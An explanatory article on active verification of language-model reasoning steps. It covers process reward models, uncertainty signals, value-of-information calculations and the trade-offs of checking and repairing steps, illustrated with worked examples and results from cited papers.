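# Active verification of reasoning steps in language models

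## What it means to verify reasoning steps actively

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually solve a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps before they state an answer. Any of those steps can be wrong, and later steps normally build on the error. Verification means checking the steps, or the final answer, with another model, a program or a person. In active verification, the system first estimates how uncertain each step or answer is, then checks further only where there is real doubt and the result could change the answer or the decision to trust it.

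Carefully checking only some steps is attractive because most steps are correct. The test data in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) contain 1,152 steps from model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, about 7.7 steps per solution. Human annotators marked 129 of the steps, or 11.2%, as wrong. If every step had been checked carefully, almost nine in ten checks would have been of correct steps.

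### One wrong step

A fraction's denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The problem comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and the right answer is 14. Imagine that a model responds with these six steps:

1. Let x be the numerator.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. This gives x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
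4. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. Expanding the bracket, 5x = 6x − 7.
6. Therefore x = 7.

Step 5 is wrong because the 2 should multiply both terms, making the right-hand side 6x − 14. The algebra in step 6 is correct, but it starts from the wrong equation and so carries the error into the answer. Substituting 7 back into the problem gives 7/14, or one half, which shows that there is an error but not which step it is in.

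Whether step 6 also counts as wrong depends on the convention. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) follow the common convention of judging each step as if all earlier steps were correct. Under that convention, the solution has exactly one error.

A reasoning step is a unit of the written solution that a verifier can judge right or wrong given what precedes it. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that a step is usually one coherent deduction, but that researchers have defined it as narrowly as a single token (a word or word fragment) and as broadly as an entire response. A claim such as "this method checks a third of the steps" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the text was divided into steps.

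### Generators and verifiers

The generator is the model that writes the solution. The verifier judges that solution, and can be a second model, the same model with a different prompt, a program or a person. Ke and colleagues add a refiner, which rewrites a faulty solution using the verifier's feedback, and one model can fill all three roles.

Outcome scoring gives a single score to the complete solution, often based on the final answer alone, while process scoring judges each step. The two can differ when faulty reasoning leads to a correct answer. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the example of a solution to 2x + 4 = 10 that starts with x as half of 10, then subtracts 2 without explanation to get 3. The outcome score may well be high because the answer is correct, but the process score should drop at the first step.

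A process reward model is trained to score each reasoning step for correctness, typically between 0 and 1. What the score means depends on the training labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that some labels record whether the step itself is correct, while others estimate how much it contributes to reaching the right final answer. The two can differ. Fadeeva and colleagues describe steps that only restate the problem or list its constraints, which are correct but don't advance the solution. Other verifiers write a critique before giving a verdict, which helps with correcting errors but takes longer.

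### Choosing among many solutions

Many alternatives to active verification generate more text and then choose from it. Self-consistency, for example, samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer, without using a verifier. The intuition, according to Xiao and Zhu, is that correct solutions reach the same answer by different routes, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. If the generator gets the bracket wrong in one solution out of five, the vote returns 14, but if it gets the bracket wrong most of the time, the vote returns 7, and extra samples only make that wrong result more likely.

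Best-of-N samples N solutions and takes the one the verifier scores highest. It can select a correct answer that appeared only once, provided the verifier scores that solution above the wrong ones. Beam search uses the verifier during generation. After each step, the system generates several possible continuations and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that voting and reranking can't help if the generator never produced a correct solution, and that beam search with a noisy verifier can end up keeping only variations on one highly scored mistake.

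*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a verifier to rank many candidate solutions so that the system could return the top one. Lightman and colleagues instead trained a process reward model to judge individual steps, using 800,000 step labels from human labellers. It picked out a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, beating both majority voting and a verifier trained on outcomes. When choosing what to label, they favoured wrong solutions that their current verifier rated highly, and they estimated from a smaller simulation that this selection made the labels 2.6 times as data-efficient. The 1,152 steps mentioned earlier come from this dataset, so 11.2% is not a safe estimate of how often ordinary output goes wrong.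 Later researchers looked for cheaper labels, first using the success rate of sampled continuations and more recently, in *LeanPRM* (2026), using results from the proof-checking program Lean.

### From passive scoring to active verification

Suppose a process reward model gives the six steps of the fraction problem the scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.93. Passive scoring uses a fixed rule to turn these scores into a verdict and gathers no further evidence when the verdict is doubtful. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives 0.44. Xiao and Zhu also describe taking the minimum, 0.55, or the average, 0.89. The same wrong solution therefore looks about as likely to be right as wrong under the product but probably right under the average, and none of the rules can determine whether step 5 is wrong or just unfamiliar to the verifier.

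Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can also give a correct solution a low score. *Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial from the research group Ought, asks a language model for the probability that each of four steps is right in a problem about sharing cookies. All four are right, but the model's probabilities are 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, and their product is 0.18. Multiplication penalises length as well, since each additional step with a score below 1 lowers the product.

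Active verification uses the scores to choose which steps to check further. In the fraction problem, steps 1 to 4 and step 6 pass. Step 5 gets a check that takes more computation. A stronger model might expand the bracket afresh, or a short program might set x = 1 and find that 2(3x − 7) is −8 while 6x − 7 is −1. The system can then rewrite the line as 5x = 6x − 14, redo step 6 and reach 14. It has run one thorough check instead of six. If the check had confirmed step 5, the system would have stopped there, with better grounds for its answer than before.

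*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) distinguishes between weak and strong checks. A weak check, such as a process reward model's score, is noisy but uses few resources. A strong check, such as human inspection or code execution, is more reliable but uses more resources. A policy uses the weak score to decide whether to accept the response, reject it, or request the strong check.

The procedure depends on the weak scores being informative. If step 5 had scored 0.97, the procedure would not have returned to it. One desirable property is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the steps scored 0.8 are correct. But calibration alone is not enough. A verifier that scored each of those 1,152 annotated steps 0.89 would be almost perfectly calibrated on that sample but useless for choosing between them. It would lack sharpness, which is how often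 scores lie near 0 or 1.

### Three decisions that papers often merge

"Selective" or "adaptive" verification can refer to quite different choices, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

A system can review a finished attempt and decide whether to keep the answer or reopen the problem. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, built such a gate for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They reserve the phrase "active verification" for the second look itself, in which the model must construct at least two checks specific to its answer before changing it. On MATH500, the 500-problem test set from MATH, the gate reopened 48.2% of the problems and accuracy reached 76.3%, compared with 59.0% for the first attempts and 75.5% when every problem got a second look. The 0.8-point difference between selective and universal second looks was not statistically significant.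 A longer first attempt did about as well with fewer tokens, so any result of this kind needs to be compared with that baseline.

Many of the failed first attempts reached the length limit before finishing. A simple gate using features such as token count and whether the attempt had finished reached 75.9%, only 0.4 points behind the best trained language-model gate, so a system can evidently become good at choosing problems without locating a wrong step.

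Active verification can involve choosing **which steps within a solution to check**, as in the decision to use the strong check on step 5 of the fraction problem. *ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) makes a similar choice in order to speed up a large model. A small model drafts the steps, the large model writes its own version of each, and the small model judges whether the two are equivalent. The large model takes over the judgement only when the small model's confidence falls below a threshold. On MATH500, one small model agreed with the large model's verdicts 56% of the time overall, but 81% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9, which it was in 61% of cases. For a second pair of models, agreement was 71% overall and 87% in the confident cases, which made up 85% of the total. These results are encouraging for passing on only the doubtful steps, but they measure agreement with the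 large model's opinion about equivalence, so a step that both models got wrong in the same way would count as a success.

A system that verifies steps while the solution is still being written must decide how many candidate next steps to check at each point. After step 4, for example, the generator might propose 5x = 6x − 7, 5x = 6x − 14 and several other continuations. Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, first discards malformed candidates using rule-based tests that need no verifier calls, then ranks the rest and varies the number of checks with the spread of their ranking scores. With a fixed number of checks per point, a one-billion-parameter generator solved 51.8% of the MATH test problems, using an average of 54.0 verifier calls per problem. The full system solved 55.2% with 44.8 calls. Qu credits the varying number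 of checks, but the full system also includes a learned ranking term that the fixed version seems to lack, so some of the gain may come from better ranking.

### Two goals

An extra check can be used to find out whether an answer is right, or to get the right answer more often. The two goals are easy to confuse because the same check may do both.

Suppose the strong check finds the error in step 5, and the system, which cannot repair it, withholds the answer and passes the problem to a person. Accuracy has not improved, because the generator still has no correct solution, but the user doesn't receive a wrong answer of 7 presented with confidence. In many settings, that is most of the benefit. Confirming a correct answer also leaves accuracy unchanged, but it gives the user more reason to trust the answer. When the goal is to help users judge which answers to trust, the relevant measurements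 are how well the system's confidence tracks correctness and how many errors remain among the answers it accepts.

Raising accuracy requires changing answers, but a change can make a right answer wrong as well as a wrong answer right. Dip and colleagues recorded both kinds of change. On GSM8K, giving every problem a second look spoiled 1.25% of the answers but left accuracy at exactly 93.40%, so it must have corrected the same share. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it spoiled 5.94% of the answers and accuracy fell from 76.49% to 72.32%, which means it corrected less than 2%. Because net accuracy combines the two kinds of change, anyone responsible for individual results will want them counted separately.

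### What a check costs

Whether a check is worth making depends on its price, and papers state prices in units that do not convert easily.

The simplest unit is the verifier call, which is one request for a judgement, but calls can cover very different amounts of work. Lightman and colleagues score all the steps of a solution in a single pass, while Ought's tutorial uses a separate prompt for each step, so the fraction problem would take one call by the first method and six by the second. Qu counts 64 calls for best-of-64, one for each complete solution, and compares them with calls that each examine one candidate step.

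Token counts are a finer measure, provided they include every token used. The gate of Dip and colleagues used 26.8% fewer tokens after the first attempt than a second look at every MATH500 problem did. Including the first attempt, the average fell from 8,125 to 7,104 tokens per problem, a reduction of about 13%.

The computation needed for each token also depends on the size of the model that processes it, which is the reason for counting arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. In their main experiments, Fadeeva and colleagues use two scoring models with 7 billion parameters each to guide a generator with 1.5 billion. Each token a scoring model reads therefore takes nearly five times as much arithmetic as a token the generator writes. They measure computation by the number of generated tokens, which excludes the tokens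 the scoring models read. Liu and He instead report elapsed time, with speedups of up to 2.24 times over the large model working alone. Elapsed time depends on the hardware and on how much of the work can run in parallel.

Of the resources that verification uses, human time is the hardest to measure on a common scale. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, the strong check may be a person reading the response, and a medical or legal question may require a specialist. A policy that saves thousands of tokens but sends a few more cases to the specialist probably makes the system more expensive to run.

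## Working out whether a check is worth its cost

Whether a check is worth running depends on the resources it takes and on what it is likely to achieve, which researchers measure in two ways. Information gain is the uncertainty that the check removes. Value of information is how much the check improves a decision, such as whether to release an answer or withhold it. A check can remove a fair amount of uncertainty without improving the decision.

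Suppose a solution has four steps, and a calibrated verifier gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.90 of being right. The answer is right only if all four steps are. If errors in different steps are independent, the answer is right with probability 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.587.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a statement that is true with probability p, the entropy in bits is

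H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, as for a fair coin toss. For the statement "the final answer is correct", p = 0.587 and the entropy is 0.978 bits, so the answer is almost as uncertain as a coin toss even though each of the four scores looks reassuring on its own.

Expected information gain is the entropy before a check minus the average entropy after it. A perfect check of step 2 passes with probability 0.70, which raises the probability that the answer is right to 0.838 and leaves 0.639 bits of entropy. It fails with probability 0.30, in which case the answer is certainly wrong and no entropy remains. The average entropy after the check is 0.70 × 0.639 = 0.448 bits, so the check removes about 0.53 bits. A perfect check removes about 0.14 bits for step 4, 0.07 for step 3 and 0.03 for step 1.

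Lindley (1956) proposed the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It ignores the direction in which a belief changes. A check that finds step 2 wrong removes all 0.978 bits of uncertainty but leaves the system with an answer that is certainly wrong. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, where they trained models to search for evidence. Rewarding any fall in entropy could reward a model for becoming confident in a wrong answer, so they rewarded increases in the probability of the correct one. That works in training, where the correct answer is known, but not when a system is checking a new problem.

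Measuring a check in bits can also understate its value. If 1,024 answers are equally likely, testing one yields only about 0.01 bits on average, but if the test accepts that answer, the problem is solved. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) makes this point about accepted answers and notes that no single number, including expected information gain, can rank sources of information for every task.

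### Why a check has to be able to change the decision

If a system always releases its answer, whatever a check finds, the check doesn't change its error rate. For example, 41.3% of a system's answers might be wrong before any check. A perfect check of step 2 passes the step in 70% of cases, where 16.2% of answers are wrong, and fails it in the other 30%, where all of them are wrong. The overall error rate is still 0.70 × 0.162 + 0.30 × 1 = 41.3%. The check gives much better information about which answers are wrong, but users receive exactly the same answers.

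*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same holds for any fixed action. The paper is about software agents that act on stored memories, but its argument applies to any check that leaves the world unchanged and whose results update beliefs by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the check's possible results, the action's expected loss is the same after the check as before. A system that scored each check by how much it reduced the expected loss of the planned action, minus the check's cost, would therefore give every check a negative score and never run one.

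The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the usual remedy in 1966, which is to let the action depend on the result:

value of information = expected payoff when choosing the best action after seeing the result − expected payoff of the best action without it.

For a risk-neutral decision maker, as assumed in the example here, this is an expected gain in money. When attitudes to risk matter, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two versions: the increase in expected utility and the highest price worth paying.

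Suppose a system earns 1 for releasing a right answer, loses L for releasing a wrong one, and earns 0 for withholding an answer. It should release an answer when the probability that the answer is right exceeds L/(1 + L). Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) derive this kind of threshold for medical diagnosis in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, first presented in 1991. They recommend a test only if its value exceeds its cost, and point out that a test has no value when every possible result leaves the probability on the same side of the threshold.

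The table gives the value of perfect checks at three penalties, before subtracting their cost.

| Steps checked | Uncertainty removed (bits) | Value, penalty 1 | Value, penalty 3 | Value, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.50 and the system releases the answer unless a check fails. Checking step 2 prevents it from releasing a wrong answer 30% of the time. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75 and the system withholds the answer by default. A pass on step 2 raises the probability to 0.838, so the system can release the answer. Checking step 4 provides 0.14 bits of information, but it has no value for this decision because even a pass raises the probability only to 0.652, and the system still withholds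 the answer.

Without a repair, the generator gets 58.7% of problems right whichever of these checks is used. At a penalty of 1, the perfect check of step 2 raises accuracy among the released answers to 83.8%, but only because the system withholds 30% of the answers.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) shows the same effect in a panel of seven language models that voted on whether 3,241 pieces of code were correct. Shu replaced one randomly chosen model's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the tests for that code. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points where the panel had split 4–3 and did not change elsewhere, because one vote can't overturn a majority of 5–2 or larger. Running the tests only on 4–3 splits, and always replacing a vote from the majority, raised overall accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62% with tests run in 16.2% of cases.

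The zero follows from arithmetic, so the evidence is the size of the gain on close votes. That gain is partly due to favourable tests, which came from the same suite that defined correctness and so could never reject a correct program. The voting rule also limited the effect of the tests, because 370 of the panel's 569 errors occurred where the majority was too large for a single vote to matter. Following the test result alone would have given 87.60%.

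A check can be worthless because the stakes are too low or too high. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent with a shipping address stored 60 days ago should use it unchecked for routine documents but confirm it before shipping something valuable. They also prove that when the check is imperfect and the stakes are high enough, it is best to decline without checking. Suppose a check of the whole four-step answer is correct 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. A pass raises the answer's probability of being right from 0.587 to 0.927, and a fail lowers it to 0.136. If the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 12.8, the system should withhold the answer even after a pass. If the penalty is below about 0.16, it should release the answer even after a fail. The check can be worth running only between those two penalties, where its result changes the decision. The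 policy in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* similarly uses the strong check only when the weak check's score falls in a middle range.

Many of the checks that language models run on their own work seem to have little value. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to classify the steps in reasoning models' solutions to mathematics problems, and found that about 85–95% of rechecks confirmed an earlier result. Those rechecks weren't necessarily wasteful. If a step has a 10% chance of being wrong, a perfect check will confirm it 90% of the time and could still be worth making for the other 10%. Long and colleagues provide better evidence by interrupting rechecks that resembled ones with a poor record of finding errors. The models then used up to 20.3% fewer tokens while maintaining their accuracy.

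### Checks that are useful only together

With a penalty of 9, the system should release the four-step answer only if its probability of being correct is above 0.90. No single check, even a perfect one, can raise the probability that high, so each check has a value of zero on its own. A system that scores checks one at a time would therefore run none of them and withhold every answer.

But if steps 2 and 4 both pass, the probability rises to 0.931. That happens 63% of the time, and releasing the answer then earns 0.931 − 9 × 0.069 = 0.31 on average, so the pair of checks is worth about 0.20. If each check costs 0.05, the system should start with step 2 and check step 4 only if step 2 passes. This order costs 0.085 on average, compared with 0.095 for the reverse, because step 2 is more likely to fail and end the process early.

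Adding step 3 to the pair raises the value to 0.48, so the third check adds more than the second did. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that value of information need not have diminishing returns, even in simple models. Their intuition is that it may take several observations to justify a change of action.

Information gain can have the same problem. Steps 2 and 4 together remove 0.75 bits, more than the 0.67 they remove separately. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, contains an extreme case. If two fair coins are tossed, seeing either one alone removes 0 bits of uncertainty about whether they differ, but seeing both removes the full bit. Something similar could happen in algebra if two lines might each contain a sign error and the errors would cancel.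 Finding that one line is wrong wouldn't show whether the final sign is wrong.

Krause and Guestrin show that choosing checks one at a time, always picking the most informative, achieves at least 63% of the information gain of the best set of the same size if the observations are independent given the unknown quantity. Several independent checks of one step meet this condition. Checks of different steps generally don't when the unknown is whether the whole answer is correct, because if the answer is wrong, finding step 2 right makes an error in step 4 more likely.

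Considering every sequence of checks would avoid the problem, but the number of sequences grows too quickly. Heckerman and colleagues instead rank the checks by their individual net value. If none is worthwhile alone, they calculate the value of the first two together, then the first three, and so on. In the example with a penalty of 9, the individual values are all zero, so a designer would need another way to rank the checks, such as information gain. Wang and colleagues look two checks ahead when no single check is worthwhile. In the example, this would find steps 2 and 4 directly.

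It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) constructs problems on which selecting tests one at a time does far worse than the best policy, whether the selection uses information gain or value of information. But Heckerman and colleagues report that an early expert system for heart disease lost no significant diagnostic accuracy by looking only one test ahead. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, their limited-lookahead method matched an exact planner on every reported measure when both had the same information. It also spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs, without approving more harmful actions. Those checks were on an agent's memories, so the saving may not carry over to reasoning steps.

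### Repairing steps with an imperfect check

Whether repairs do more good than harm depends on the check, the repair and the step. Suppose a check catches a wrong step with probability s = 0.8 and flags a correct one with probability f = 0.1. The system redoes every flagged step. The new version is correct with probability r = 0.5 if the old one was wrong, and k = 0.8 if the old one was correct.

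For a step that was right with probability p, helpful fixes add (1 − p)·s·r to its correctness and harmful changes remove p·f·(1 − k). The change is therefore

(1 − p)·s·r − p·f·(1 − k) = 0.4(1 − p) − 0.02p.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point, p = s·r / [s·r + f·(1 − k)], or about 0.95. On average, checking and redoing improves a step when p is below this value and makes it worse when p is above it.

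Checking raises the probability that step 2 is correct from 0.70 to 0.806, and that step 4 is correct from 0.90 to 0.922. Step 3, almost exactly at the break-even point, rises from 0.95 to 0.951, while step 1 falls from 0.98 to 0.968. Checking all four steps raises the probability of a correct answer from 58.7% to 68.4%. Checking only steps 2 and 4 raises it to 69.2% with half the checks and fewer repairs, about 0.48 per solution instead of 0.73.

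Adding a check of step 3 to those two checks raises accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points. Being below the break-even point is not enough to justify a check, because the formula leaves out the cost. If a correct answer is worth $1, it is worth spending up to 8.9 cents on the first check of step 2, including any repair. Once step 2 has been checked, checking step 4 is worth about 1.7 cents and checking step 3 is worth less than 0.1 cents.

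Checking step 1 causes a loss because every flag leads to a repair. After a flag, step 1 still has an 86% chance of being right, because most flags on such a reliable step are false. Redoing it would lower that to 76%. A system that took the original probability into account would ignore the flag, so the check would have zero value but do no harm. For step 2, a flag lowers the probability to 23% and redoing the step raises it to 57%, so the repair makes sense.

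The break-even point depends on how good the check and the repair are. If the false-flag rate rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the break-even point would fall to about 0.87, and checking step 4 would become harmful under the same rule. Dip and colleagues found that second looks lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Their results imply a break-even point of about 49%, far below the model's starting accuracy of 76%.

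The same arithmetic gives a limit on repeated self-correction. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced two rates for it: the confidence level, CL, is the probability that a right answer stays right, and the critique score, CS, is the probability that a wrong one becomes right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that both rates stay constant and derive

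accuracy after a round = (CL − CS) × accuracy before it + CS.

Over repeated rounds, accuracy approaches a limit of CS / (1 − CL + CS), whatever its starting value. CS is the chance that a round corrects a wrong step, and CL is the chance that it leaves a correct step correct. In the example, CS = s·r = 0.4 and CL = 1 − f·(1 − k) = 0.98, so the limit is 0.952. This equals the break-even point because gains and losses cancel there. Step 2's accuracy would rise from 0.70 to 0.806, then 0.867, then 0.903, with each round adding less. Yang and colleagues found that the formula closely fitted five rounds of self-correction on eight models and eight datasets. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, which are now old, and the corrections used no outside feedback.

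### Repeating the same check

That forecast for step 2 assumes that each round gives the check a new chance to find the error. But a deterministic check of unchanged text gives the same result every time, so repeating it would never catch the errors in the example's 6% of cases where step 2 is wrong and passes.

Repeated flags can mislead in the same way. One flag on step 2 raises the probability that the step is wrong from 30% to 77%. A second flag from an independent check of the same quality would raise it to 96%, but a second flag that copies the first should leave it at 77%. A system that treats the copy as independent will greatly overestimate the probability that the step is wrong.

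Checks by different models usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth using

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)·φ],

where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and with φ = 1 they are worth one. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

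In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt provided about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the model added more than changing the prompt. Neither study measured checks of mathematical steps, where the correlations could differ. An extra check can also be useful even when the number of effective votes is low. Shu's test results improved the panel's accuracy on close decisions, although they made no detectable difference to its effective votes.

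### When errors in the steps are related

If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right, their product, 58.7%, is the exact probability that the whole solution is right, even if errors aren't independent. If each score instead describes its step separately, multiplying them relies on errors being independent, and without that assumption the probability could be anywhere from 53% to 70%. It is 70% if errors overlap as much as possible, so that step 2 is wrong whenever any other step is, and 53% if no solution contains more than one error.

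Related errors also affect which checks are worthwhile. The table uses the imperfect check and repair from the example, and assumes that the outcomes for different steps are independent given which steps are wrong.

| Steps checked | Independent errors | Errors coincide as much as possible | Never more than one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 76.6% | 63.9% |
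| 2 and 4 | 69.2% | 75.9% | 66.6% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 69.3% | 74.5% | 67.2% |
| All four | 68.4% | 73.1% | 66.6% |

When errors coincide, checking step 4 as well as step 2 lowers accuracy. Step 4 is wrong only in solutions where step 2 is also wrong, so repairing it helps only if the system also repairs step 2. Meanwhile, false flags on step 4 can spoil solutions that would otherwise be right. When a solution never has more than one error, repairing that error corrects the answer, and even checking step 3 adds 0.6 points.

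Errors in real solutions may well tend to occur together, since a model that misunderstands a problem can get several steps wrong for the same reason. A designer can test for this by counting how often annotated solutions contain errors in more than one step. Checking step 2 helps in all three cases, but whether to check step 4 as well depends on that count.

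## Finding the uncertain steps

To decide which steps to check, a system must estimate how likely each one is to be wrong. It can use the generator's token probabilities, a judge's verdicts, the generator's internal states, or the way uncertainty changes over a solution. Disagreement between models, between sampled answers, or between the scores of candidate next steps also indicates uncertainty.

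Most tests of these signals report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. Other tests report PR-AUC, which summarises the share of flagged steps that are wrong across flagging cut-offs. Random scores give a PR-AUC about equal to the share of all steps that are wrong, so 0.5 is poor when half the steps are wrong but good when a tenth are. Both measures can also apply to whole answers.

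### Token probabilities

At each position, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The log-probability of the chosen token is 0 if its probability was 1, and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Suppose the generator wrote step 5 of the fraction problem, 5x = 6x − 7, as five tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.55. Their average natural log-probability is −0.13, equivalent to a probability of 0.87 per token, which looks fairly safe. The lowest log-probability is −0.60, for the 7, where the mistake is.

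*From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) uses this minimum because an average could hide one doubtful token. A small model drafts each step, and a larger one redoes any step with a low score. The full score also measures how much each token attends to the problem and the earlier steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafting and a 7-billion-parameter model redoing steps, the version that used only log-probabilities solved 83.2% of MATH500, compared with 83.0% for the large model alone and 85.4% for the full system. The log-probabilities add almost no computation because the model produces them anyway. But these accuracies are for the whole system, which also chose the most typical of several drafts, so they don't measure how well the minimum separates right steps from wrong ones.

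A single unlikely token may only reflect a choice of wording. *GUT* (2026) describes a compromise that averages the uncertainty over short runs of consecutive tokens. Another option is to measure the entropy over all the tokens the model could have written. *InfoDensity* (2026) approximates this entropy from the 20 most likely tokens, so a system doesn't need probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

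Entropy is also sensitive to wording. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy peaks often fell on words such as "for", "since" and "given", which mark the start of a new piece of reasoning. A system that flagged every peak would check many steps just because they could have begun in several ways.

Researchers disagree about how entropy behaves in wrong solutions. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that it rose where a failure began and stayed higher in the invalid segments that followed. In *ERR+* (2026), average entropy declined over correct solutions but stayed high in incorrect ones. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) instead found that entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics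 competition. The paper's explanation is that entropy measures confidence in the next token, not in the answer. For example, once a model has set up the wrong equation, the next line of algebra may be entirely predictable.

Even if a signal differs clearly on average between right and wrong steps, it may not show which individual steps are wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested several signals on individual steps of Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to GSM8K problems. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.55 and entropy 0.57. To catch 95% of the wrong steps using token probability, a system would have had to flag 92% of the right ones too.

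Token probabilities also become less reliable as a solution goes on. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured the calibration error of these probabilities, which is the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy. The error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, so the same probability can correspond to different levels of accuracy early and late in a solution.

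### Asking a judge several times

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* introduced CoT Entropy, which measures doubt in a judge's verdict instead of in the generator's text. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", meaning written reasoning.) The judge is a language model that reads the problem and the solution so far, writes a short rationale, and states whether the latest step contains an error. The system samples M rationales, c₁ to c_M, and averages the probabilities that follow them:

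p(e) = (1/M) Σₘ p(e | cₘ), where the verdict e is "error" or "no error",

CoT Entropy = −Σₑ p(e) log₂ p(e).

Suppose the judge writes five rationales about step 5. In three, it identifies the mistake, which is that the 2 should have multiplied the 7, and gives probabilities of an error of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. In the other two, it misses the mistake and gives 0.10 and 0.20. The average is 0.60 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If all five had given 0.95, the entropy would have been only 0.29 bits, because the judge would have consistently found the step wrong. Low entropy only means that the judge's verdict is consistent, whether it finds the step right or wrong.

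Of those 0.97 bits, 0.51 come from the average doubt within a rationale and 0.46 from disagreement between rationales. In tests, the disagreement predicted the judge's mistakes almost as well as the total did.

The tests used Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct as the judge, with ten sampled rationales for each of the 1,152 annotated steps. CoT Entropy predicted whether the judge's verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.680. A method based on how much the sampled responses differed in meaning reached 0.661, while average token log-probabilities scored 0.408, worse than chance. Prompting the judge to rate how likely its verdict was to be true scored 0.329. Reversing that score would have given 0.671, nearly as good as CoT Entropy, but a designer would need labelled data to know to reverse it.

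The judge was weak. It agreed with the human labels on 77.4% of steps, while marking every step correct would have agreed on 88.9%. Each step also took eleven responses from a 72-billion-parameter model, including the one that gave the main verdict, so an average solution took about 85 responses. Because it needs so many, CoT Entropy seems more useful for choosing which of a judge's verdicts to send to a person or a program than as a first screen.

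### Probes on internal states

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether the model's output is right. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the hidden states. But a probe requires access to those states and labelled examples for training, and each new model needs its own probe.

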